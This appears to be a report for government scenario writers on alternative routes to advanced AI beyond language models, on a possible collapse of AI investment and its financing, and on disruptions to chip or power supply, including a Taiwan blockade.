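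LeCun's case rests largely on data. He thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has often calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in some 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, which makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A text dataset of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, is slightly larger, so the child's advantage must come from the kind of data and from learning more efficiently. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's time there, gives this view some support. After training on more than a million hours of video, it needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple movements with a robot arm.

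AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, AMI had published theory papers by August but no model that outsiders could use. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models brittle. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a possible remedy. This world model adjusts while it plans, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

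Fortune (2025) reported LeCun as saying that world models may take about a decade to mature, but in July 2026 he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. Both timelines could be right if the early versions only control machinery. FutureSearch expects AMI's first public release in May 2028, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. It gives AMI a 15% chance of beating the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. FutureSearch admits to believing in language models, but AMI had no public model in August 2026, so it has little time to beat them before 2028.

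Other companies use the term differently. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, describes models that learn how light falls on a surface or how a garden looks from a new angle. Such a system might transform film and game design without making robots much better at planning. World Labs agreed in September to join the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, 2026).

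### Agents that learn from their own experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that developers have nearly used up the best human data and that imitation alone will not take AI far beyond human knowledge. They want agents that act over months or years and learn from measurable results. For instance, a health agent could learn from a person's sleep and heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

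Their examples include AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. The program gives results quickly, and a wrong proof harms nobody. In medicine, by contrast, a patient's recovery can take months, and no hospital would let an agent learn from thousands of mistakes. Outside mathematics and games, the method therefore needs either a very good simulator or an agent that learns from few attempts.

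Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Three of the people it had hired by September worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company's plan to build "superlearners" on Nvidia's newest chips, rented from Google.

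Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton, by contrast, wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 50 million such devices. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* explains the reasoning of Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed. They believe that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, and that an agent therefore has to keep updating what it knows. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

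Neural networks that keep learning tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, his group's method of repeatedly resetting a few of a network's least useful units. The group developed that method for a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, and curing forgetting in large systems would take further work.

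Silver and Sutton both think agents learn from experience, but Silver is renting data-centre chips while Sutton is aiming for a system that runs on 20 watts. Their shared theory is therefore too vague a premise for a scenario about data centres.

### Copying the brain's method, or the brain itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects human-level AI to come from a learning algorithm similar to the brain's. In his account, the cortex and several other regions start with almost no knowledge and learn a model of the world during life. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply rewards through built-in drives such as hunger and curiosity. Byrnes thinks a fairly simple general method exists because people used the same kind of brain to invent farming and to fly to the Moon.

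Byrnes has argued that such an AI might run on a single high-end chip. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he guesses that 30 person-years of work or less could separate a system that looks irrelevant from superintelligence, which a team of 60 could do in six months. He studies how to make such systems safe and isn't trying to build one, so there is no product or launch date to watch. His guess also assumes that researchers would need no long experiments and little new engineering after the first success, which would be unusual in AI.

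Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain without anyone having to understand intelligence. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its neurons and run the model on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in their 2008 roadmap that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second if a simple model of each neuron is enough, or 10²² if the electrical activity within each neuron matters. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵, so one emulation would need about a thousand chips on the lower estimate and ten million on the higher one.

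Scanning the brain is a larger obstacle. In 2024, researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also omits much of the information about how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning. Biologists mapped a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and decades later still had no faithful emulation of it. An emulation of a human brain before 2030 is therefore extremely unlikely.

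### Combining neural networks with explicit rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with programs that follow explicit rules. Their supporters expect them to reason more reliably, with less compute, and in ways that people can inspect.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how far rules can go without a neural network. Given a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, their program, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each, more than 5,000 times cheaper than 2025 contest entries with similar scores on a private set. Combined with the neural system that won that contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The leading language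 models score far higher on this test, though at much greater cost. Case and Danger don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI.

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives the usual objection, that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with built-in human knowledge. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report from Google DeepMind, qualifies this by arguing that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. Rules could still help make search more efficient, especially if a neural network learns when to apply them.

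### Four questions for each route

A scenario writer needs to know how much compute and what data a route would need, who would be ahead, and what people would see beforehand. Entries marked "guess" in the table are judgements, mostly inferred from existing systems. The table separates Silver's version of learning from experience from Sutton's because they need very different amounts of compute.

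| Route | Compute | Data | Who would be ahead | What people would see first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World models** | Modest so far, high at full scale because video is bulky (guess) | Video, sensor readings and robot recordings | AMI Labs, Google DeepMind or a robot maker (guess) | Robots do useful work in buildings that are new to them (guess) |
| **Experience, in Silver's version** | High, much of it for practice in simulators (guess) | Little human data, but good simulators | Ineffable, with Google DeepMind close behind (guess) | One agent becomes expert in several new fields without human examples (guess) |
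| **Experience, in Sutton's version** | About 20 watts per agent, as a target | The agent's own continuous experience | Sutton's Oak Lab or another small team (guess) | An agent learns for months without forgetting (guess) |
| **Brain-like algorithms** | Perhaps one high-end chip to run, by Byrnes's estimate | Experience comparable to a human childhood (guess) | A small team that few people know (guess) | Possibly nothing until months before |
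| **Whole brain emulation** | 1,000 to 10 million H100s per emulation, from the 2008 estimates | A full brain scan and measurements of living neurons | A publicly funded research consortium (guess) | A complete mouse brain map, then a convincing emulated mouse (guess) |
| **Neurosymbolic systems** | Tiny alone, close to a language model's when combined with one (guess) | Rules, programs and problems with checkable answers | Today's language-model developers (guess) | Cheap systems match large models on new reasoning tests (guess) |

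The last column affects how a team can use a branch. A department could wait for signs of brain emulation, since a mouse brain would probably be emulated years before a human one. If Byrnes is right, waiting for signs of a brain-like algorithm would leave the department almost no time to respond.

### Would language models absorb the alternatives?

Language-model developers have repeatedly adopted ideas from rival approaches. Reasoning models use reinforcement learning, and current systems also search through possible answers, look up documents and run code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls such additions evolutions of the current paradigm and reserves the term "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures. It counts continual learning and better memory as evolutions because many researchers are already working on them with frontier-scale models.

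On this view, another approach is unlikely to replace language models outright. A developer with a frontier model can add a promising idea to that model, use its existing data centres and sell the result to its existing customers. AMI and Ineffable together raised about as much as Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in three weeks. Even AlphaProof contains a pretrained language model, and AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told TechCrunch in July that world models complement language models and won't replace them.

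The argument is more persuasive about what a system will be called than about how much compute it will need. A system could still count as a language model even if most of its training were no longer on text. *From AGI to ASI* reports that later training stages, which often use reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have begun to match or overtake training on text as the largest use of compute.

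Continual learning could change costs even more. A provider now saves money by using a single copy of a model to answer many customers at once. If every customer's agent kept learning, each would need its own version, and the provider would lose much of that saving unless it could keep the differences between versions small.

Absorbing an idea can also take long enough for the leaders to change. A language-model developer can copy a published algorithm within months, but would need longer to match ten years of recordings from a robot maker's factories, and may have to buy the company or pay for access. A scenario writer who accepts the absorption argument should still decide how long absorption takes and what the developers have to buy.

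### How scenario writers have handled other routes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations as separate routes. Bostrom argued that having several routes made eventual success more likely, even if any one of them failed. He also compared how much warning they would give. He was confident that emulation would not succeed within about 15 years because several necessary technologies were missing, but thought a sudden insight in AI was conceivable, though unlikely. This comparison is useful to anyone writing signposts, although the book is not a set of scenarios.

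Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) presents a complete scenario for one route, in which brain emulations arrive before other human-level AI. Hanson works out the consequences, including wages close to the cost of running an emulation and an economy that doubles every month or so. He could be that specific because the route determines that the workers are copies of people and that more hardware means more workers.

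Recent government scenario sets contain much less about these routes. In Slow Burn, GO-Science mentions new architectures only in the outlook to 2040, after language models have stalled. That order is plausible, since *From AGI to ASI* also predicts that paradigm shifts will come mainly when the current method reaches its ceiling. But investors funded AMI and Ineffable while language models were improving quickly, so an alternative could also arrive without a stall.

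None of the four scenario sets compared earlier has a full branch for world models, brain-like algorithms or emulation. The closest thing to one in the published sets is Unpredictable Advanced AI, the 2023 scenario built on combinations of narrow systems.

Genewein's essay for the DeepMind Institute, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), lists paradigm shifts among four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* discusses the same four, but most of its section on paradigm shifts describes evolutions instead, on the grounds that true shifts are "near impossible" to predict. That is a fair reason for a forecaster to leave them out, but scenario writers use branches for developments they can't predict.

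### When to write a branch and when a sentence is enough

None of these routes is likely to lead the frontier by 2030. If each of the six rows in the table had an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. The real figure is probably lower, because emulation has almost no chance by then and several of the other routes would benefit from the same stall in language models. A language model good enough to design experiments could raise the figure by helping with research on these routes.

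For most scenario sets that end in 2030, one sentence is therefore enough: "In every scenario, the leading developers build on language models until 2030, though they may adopt parts of other approaches." The branch in which the method changes in some unnamed way covers the remaining risk reasonably well. Scenarios for a three-year hospital booking service contract, for example, need nothing more.

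A scenario set should include a full branch for these routes if it runs to about 2035 or later, when LeCun's decade would be over. It should also include one if the plan would fail without a particular feature of language models, such as their need for large data centres, their written reasoning, which inspectors can read, or their weakness at physical work. A health department designing a hospital that will open in 2032 and stand for 50 years has good reason to consider robots that can lift patients and fetch supplies, because they affect the width of corridors and the number of lifts.

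That department might write a branch in which a robot maker starts selling, in 2033, a ward assistant that learns the layout of a new hospital within a day. The assistant runs on chips inside the robot, so a shortage of data centres doesn't limit its use. Language-model developers take two years to produce a rival because they lack recordings of robots at work. Hospitals keep using language models for letters and bookings, so the new method takes over only part of the market. The department could then shorten the developers' delay from two years to six months and see whether the hospital's design or its choice of supplier would change.

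## Writing a branch in which AI investment collapses

A market crash needs its own branch because spending on AI can collapse while the technology still works. AI companies and their suppliers now borrow much of the money for data centres, so the branch has to start with who is funding them and when those funders expect their money back.

### Who pays for the buildout

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the spending. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Until recently they could pay for this out of profits. But their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive.

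The companies therefore borrow. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. The US Federal Reserve counts all debt tied to advanced computing, a wider category. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of this debt by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

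A growing part of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' own accounts. Instead, a separate company borrows from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, leases the data centre to a hyperscaler, and repays the loan from the rent. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. For example, Meta built its $27 billion Hyperion data centre through a joint venture in which Blue Owl Capital owned 80% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

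Official estimates of these commitments differ in what they include. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies in guarantees, leases that had not started, and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. The Bank of England's figure of just over $4 trillion also includes debt already on the books, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Neither figure is an estimate of losses. The companies will pay much of the money over many years, and some of it only if a guarantee falls due.

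Suppliers also finance their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales before anyone outside the deal has paid for AI. The European Central Bank warns that such arrangements inflate the expected revenues of both sides. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also report income when the value of their stakes in Anthropic rises.

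Finally, developers sell shares. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market listing on record (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). OpenAI hopes to list in the first half of 2027 but has found private money harder to raise. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year.

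### What the spending has to earn

A rough calculation gives the revenue that one year's spending requires:

revenue needed each year = spending ÷ (years of use × margin)

The margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the cost of the equipment. The base case uses the midpoint of the four companies' plans, $730 billion, with an equipment life of five years and a margin of 50%. The equipment costs $146 billion for each year of use, so it has to bring in $292 billion a year in revenue to earn back its price. Each of the other rows changes one input.

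| Assumption | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| **Base case** | $292 billion |
| **Equipment lasts 3 years** | $487 billion |
| **Equipment lasts 6 years** | $243 billion |
| **Margin of 25%** | $584 billion |
| **Margin of 60%** | $243 billion |
| **Buildings, 35% of the cost, last 20 years** | $215 billion |
| **Investors also require a 10% annual return** | $385 billion |
| **Companies spend $730 billion every year from 2026 to 2030** | $1,460 billion in 2030 |

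The 35% for buildings is Google's share in the third quarter. Google expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres between seven and forty years. The margin affects the result more than any other input to the formula over these ranges, and outsiders know little about it. Continued spending has an even larger effect, because by 2030 the companies would have five years of equipment to pay for at once.

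Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, by 虎嗅's figures. Together the two companies take in about $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year, a little over a third of the $292 billion in the base case. If that revenue doubles every year, it will reach the base case in about 17 months. At 50% growth it will take two and a half years, and at 20% more than five, by which time the equipment will be due for replacement. To reach $1,460 billion by the end of 2030, revenue would have to grow by 92% a year.

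The result therefore depends most on revenue growth, which can change quickly. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters. At the end of November its annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below its target.

The comparison leaves out the money Google and Meta earn by using AI in search and advertising, and some of the $730 billion pays for ordinary cloud services and Amazon's warehouses. But the total excludes Oracle, xAI and every Chinese company. Adding the cloud companies' AI sales to the developers' revenue would count some money twice, because the developers spend part of their revenue on cloud computing.

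### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's main concern is that losses could spread, because bond funds, insurers and banks all have money in the buildout and losses in one place could make them sell or stop lending elsewhere. It also warned that the companies' commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It did not predict that investors would do so, and it judged that the British financial system had been resilient during the autumn's swings in AI shares.

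Cloud sales are the best evidence that the spending is justified. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter and Microsoft Azure's grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was well above the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. But some cloud sales are less secure than they appear, because AI developers pay for them with investors' money. OpenAI, for example, made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter.

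Both arguments can be right, because the buildout could pay for itself over ten years and some borrowers could still default in the third year, when interest falls due before the revenue arrives. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate in *Financing the AI boom*, but thought the boom would last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. In October, Eren (2026) found in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt was paying for a rising share of the investment. Much of that debt will still be outstanding in 2030, so a set of scenarios that ends that year should include a collapse even if its writers expect the spending to pay off eventually.

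### How a collapse would unfold

Suppose that in the spring of 2028 a leading developer misses its revenue target for the second quarter in a row. Share prices would react within hours. On 4 December 2026 Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8% and the Nasdaq index by 2.4%, after news of OpenAI's flat revenue and a hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Shares in energy companies and data-centre contractors also fell, according to *“钱”途未卜* (卓 and 陈, 2026). Two weeks earlier, companies listed on the Nasdaq had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, but prices then partly recovered. To cause a collapse in AI investment, a fall in share prices has to last long enough to affect lending.

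By the summer, some data-centre owners have to replace loans that fall due. An owner whose site earns $800 million a year after running costs can pay the interest on a $10 billion loan at 6%, which is $600 million a year. If the new loan charges 10%, the interest is $1 billion and the owner can't pay. The BIS has warned that private lenders may pull back at such a time and that guarantees may fall due (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026). A hyperscaler that has to honour a guarantee then looks riskier to its own lenders. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, thinks secrecy could worsen the selling because investors would not know who was exposed.

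In the autumn, owners stop work on sites without a signed tenant, and hyperscalers postpone the later phases of their own sites. Both finish most of their nearly complete sites because they have already spent most of the money. One company's cut is not enough to show that this pullback has begun. For example, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

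In 2029, chips from bankrupt companies sell at low prices, and the buyers have little reason to switch them off. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rented out constantly at $2 an hour, it brings in $17,500 a year, so rental prices could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity. Developers that cannot raise money sell themselves to companies with cash, and a buyer may then have two developers' chips for its next training run.

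After a collapse in investment, training runs would shrink late, if at all, because chips already on order would keep arriving through 2028. If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year until then, chips sold in 2028 would make up about 60% of the world's stock and could run until about 2033. A developer that rents its chips could lose them as soon as it missed a payment, but another company could then use them. The branch should have construction fall sharply in 2028 and 2029 and the largest training runs stop growing a year or two later. From then on, slower compute growth would delay when AI can do longer tasks, as in the base path.

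### What railways and fibre left behind

Investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s paid a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction spending did not peak until 1847, because companies kept calling in the instalments. About a third of the lines Parliament authorised were never built, but Britain's network still roughly tripled between 1844 and 1850, and passenger numbers kept rising.

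Telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than they could use. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, as some AI suppliers do now. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing listed about $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. Internet traffic was still roughly doubling every year, and video and cloud services later used much of the cheap fibre.

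Both busts happened while the technology still worked and its use was growing. They are good models for a collapse caused by overbuilding or expensive credit, but not for one that follows a technical plateau.

Chips also lose value much faster than track or fibre. Trains could run on the same routes for generations, and engineers could increase the capacity of old fibre by replacing the equipment at each end, but nobody can upgrade an installed chip like that. If new chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, a dollar will buy 3.7 times as much computing after five years (1.3⁵). A bust might slow the development of new chips and keep old ones useful for longer. Even so, a hospital or university hoping to use cheap spare capacity would probably have only a few years to do so. The buildings and grid connections would last longer, and a later owner could use them for new chips.

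### The 2028 corrections in the British scenarios

GO-Science doesn't identify the 2028 market correction in either Slow Burn or Open Frontier as a cause or a result of slower progress.

GO-Science gives no reason for the correction in Slow Burn. Progress slows only after 2028, so the correction could have contributed to the slowdown by reducing funding for chips. After the correction, developers also put more effort into industrial buildout and turning existing models into products than into better software. But investors might equally have left because they saw the technical limits coming.

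In Open Frontier, the correction starts when businesses switch to cheap open-weight models and the leading developers' valuations fall. A shortage of compute both encourages that switch and slows progress, so neither the correction nor the slowdown has to cause the other. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB has warned of a similar trigger, in which cheaper models could undermine the earnings that investors expect from AI companies.

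Both corrections are mild. In Slow Burn, credit and business investment contract and many start-ups fail, but Britain avoids a recession and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. By comparison, the Nasdaq took about 15 years to return to its peak after the dot-com crash. A department that wants to test its plans against a collapse should therefore write a harsher branch than either correction. It should also specify why investors leave. For example, a large training run might disappoint them, or they might leave for another reason and fewer chip orders then slow progress.

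### Telling one bust from another

The cause of the bust determines what could end it. If investment collapsed because larger models were bringing little improvement, new money alone would achieve little. If lenders withdrew while models were still improving, building could resume once credit became cheaper. A health department that is offered a cheap ten-year contract for an existing model might accept in the first case, but in the second it should insist on the right to switch to a better one.

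The signposts below suit a branch written in December 2026, and the thresholds are judgements.

| Cause of the bust | Signposts | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Models stop improving** | METR's doubling time rises above seven months before spending falls. Two new generations of models bring the leading developers, taken together, almost no extra revenue. | Spare chips run existing models until someone finds a new method |
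| **Credit becomes too expensive** | Hyperscalers pay two percentage points more on new bonds while customers still wait for capacity. Utilities and property developers cancel projects at the same time. | Building resumes when interest rates fall |
| **Companies build too much, or cheaper rivals take the revenue** | The rent for a given chip halves within a year while AI use keeps rising. New data centres open without tenants. Businesses move to open-weight models. | Lenders lose money, users pay less and models may keep improving |

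The threshold for chip rents should be high because rents are expected to fall anyway. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the rent for an old one would normally drop by about 23% a year. A drop of half in one year would therefore suggest too much capacity or too little demand.

The conditions for the second kind of bust are already partly in place. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes central banks around the world raising interest rates in response to higher energy prices. ECB President Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote to two members of the European Parliament that the hyperscalers' large bond issues had raised their own borrowing costs. But she found only small, temporary effects on similar companies and said euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly.

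The first row uses the leading developers' combined revenue because one company's sales can stall when its customers move to a rival. OpenAI's flat revenue, for example, could look like evidence of a plateau, since its newest model, GPT-6.2, disappointed many customers, but 虎嗅 also points to stronger competition from Anthropic and Google.

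## Writing a branch in which power or chip supply is disrupted

In a supply disruption, unlike a market crash, developers still have money for new data centres but cannot buy enough chips or get enough power to run them. Power shortages usually build over years, while a blockade of Taiwan would cut off most new AI chips almost at once, so a scenario set needs separate branches for the two.

### The narrow points in the chain

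Some steps in making AI hardware depend on only a few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on chips. TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan to make most of the world's AI processors. Packaging lines then join each processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply it with data. The finished chips need a data center with transformers and either a grid connection or generators. The times in the table are rough estimates.

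| Narrow point | Concentration | Time to replace | Effect of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EUV lithography machines** | One maker, ASML | 10 years or more | Slow, because existing machines keep running |
| **Leading-edge fabrication** | At least 62% of capacity in Taiwan | 4–5 years for a new factory | Sudden |
| **Advanced packaging** | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan | 1–3 years | Sudden |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | Three main makers, two of them South Korean | 2–4 years | Sudden |
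| **Transformers and gas turbines** | Few makers of the largest models | 2–7 years | Slow |
| **Grid connections** | One operator in each area | 2–10 years | Slow |

ASML has the most complete monopoly in the table, but chipmakers that lost access to new machines could keep using the ones they have until spare parts ran out. A blockade of Taiwan would do damage much sooner, even though other countries also make advanced chips.

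Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking differ. A Bloomberg Economics analysis that Insurance Journal reprinted in February 2026 puts it at 62% for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives 92% for chips of 10 nanometres and smaller. Taiwan's share of AI chips is probably closer to 92%, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all rely on TSMC.

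Packaging and memory could stay scarce even if Taiwan is safe. Epoch AI reports that between 2026 and 2028, TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 to 14 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once. Each chip will then use more packaging capacity and have room for more memory.

### Slow limits on power

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, so developers will not build all of them.

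The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. An earlier IEA article, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, projects that it will triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year.

This projection implies much slower growth in compute than the trend in chip sales does. If chips do about 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year, roughly what Epoch AI assumed in 2024, compute grows 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75-fold a year. The world's stock at the end of 2030 would then be about 9 times that of 2026, compared with 39 times if chip sales stay on trend. A team that takes its electricity figures from the IEA and its chip figures from Epoch AI could easily end up with millions of chips that have no power. Efficiency may rise faster, since Nvidia claims that its newest generation does 5.4 times as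 much per megawatt as the last. Electricity use could also exceed the IEA's projection, but the projection gives a team reasonable numbers for a branch in which power limits the buildout.

Builders can work around a slow grid in several ways. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects in connection queues, including renewables, batteries and data centres. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connections could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. A data centre with a flexible connection might run on batteries for a few hours on the coldest evenings.

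Other builders generate their own power. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate that on-site gas plants could supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts, about three to five times what forecasters expected OpenAI to have at the end of 2026. But orders for gas turbines for data centres rose by 70% in 2025, so builders who avoid the wait for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead.

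Companies can also build in countries with spare power, but Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that a hostile state may see the sites as targets.

High electricity prices matter much less than a shortage of electricity. War in the Middle East disrupted gas markets in 2026 and raised the cost of generating power in many regions, yet the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) still forecast that world demand would grow by 3.6% that year. The electricity for an AI chip costs so little compared with the rent the chip earns that its owner would keep it running even if electricity prices tripled. A branch about disrupted power should therefore focus on grid connections and equipment that arrive years late.

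### Estimates of a Taiwan crisis

Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade of Taiwan and a war there between the United States and China.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| **Output of advanced electronics** | Down 60% | Down 75% outside China |
| **Trade between the US and China** | Tariffs of 50% | Stops |
| **World GDP in the first year** | Down 5.3% | Down 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |
| **US GDP** | Down 3.2% | Down 6.6% |
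| **Chinese GDP** | Down 8.9% | Down 11% |

These figures depend on some strong assumptions. Bloomberg assumes that factories cut output in line with the chip shortage, since a carmaker cannot finish a car that lacks one essential chip. It also assumes that the war stays non-nuclear and within the Asia-Pacific region. For simplicity, both crises last a year in the model, although Bloomberg thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner than the model assumes. It also says that a crash in AI shares could increase the losses.

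The Rhodium Group, a research firm, had earlier estimated that industries using Taiwanese chips would lose about $1.6 trillion in a year-long blockade. That is much lower than Bloomberg's blockade estimate, which works out to nearly $6 trillion for the whole economy. Rhodium left out sanctions, military escalation and second-order effects, and called its estimate conservative.

Bloomberg considers both crises unlikely for now. It rates a further rise in tension, costing 0.2% of world GDP, as the most likely of its five scenarios.

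New factories outside Taiwan will reduce the damage only gradually. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, but Nvidia's new Rubin processors need a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC planned to bring to Arizona in 2027 or 2028. The first Nvidia processors made in Arizona also had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In Japan, the state-backed company Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027, though it has never made chips in volume. TSMC's planned factory in Dresden is for older kinds of chips, used mainly in cars and industry. Bloomberg expects expansion in the United States and Europe to cut the number of German cars at risk from 1.9 million in 2026 to about 1 million in 2030. AI developers will probably depend on Taiwan for longer than carmakers do.

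### A year without new chips

Neither estimate covers AI compute, but we can roughly estimate the effect on it from the current growth rate. Suppose a blockade starts on 1 January 2028 and lasts a year. The table keeps the earlier assumptions of 2.5-fold annual growth and no retired chips, and sets the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2026 to 1. In the last column, sales in 2029 equal what they would have been in 2028 without the blockade, then grow at the same rate as before.

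| New chips lost in 2028 | Stock at the end of 2028 | End of 2030, if sales return straight to the old trend | End of 2030, if sales resume a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6.3 | 39 | 39 |
| **62%** | 3.9 | 37 | 17 |
| **All** | 2.5 | 35 | 16 |

If the supply of new chips stops entirely, the world ends 2028 with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, but still 2.5 times as much as in 2026. By 2030, how production recovers matters far more than how much of it stopped. The last column is more plausible after a long blockade, because TSMC could hardly expand its Taiwanese factories while no equipment was arriving. Exports could also take months to restart if the factories had stood idle, according to Bloomberg.

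Compute in use would keep rising after the blockade began, because companies would still be installing chips they had already received. With a four-month delay between sale and use, and sales growing at the current rate, it would rise by about another third before levelling off.

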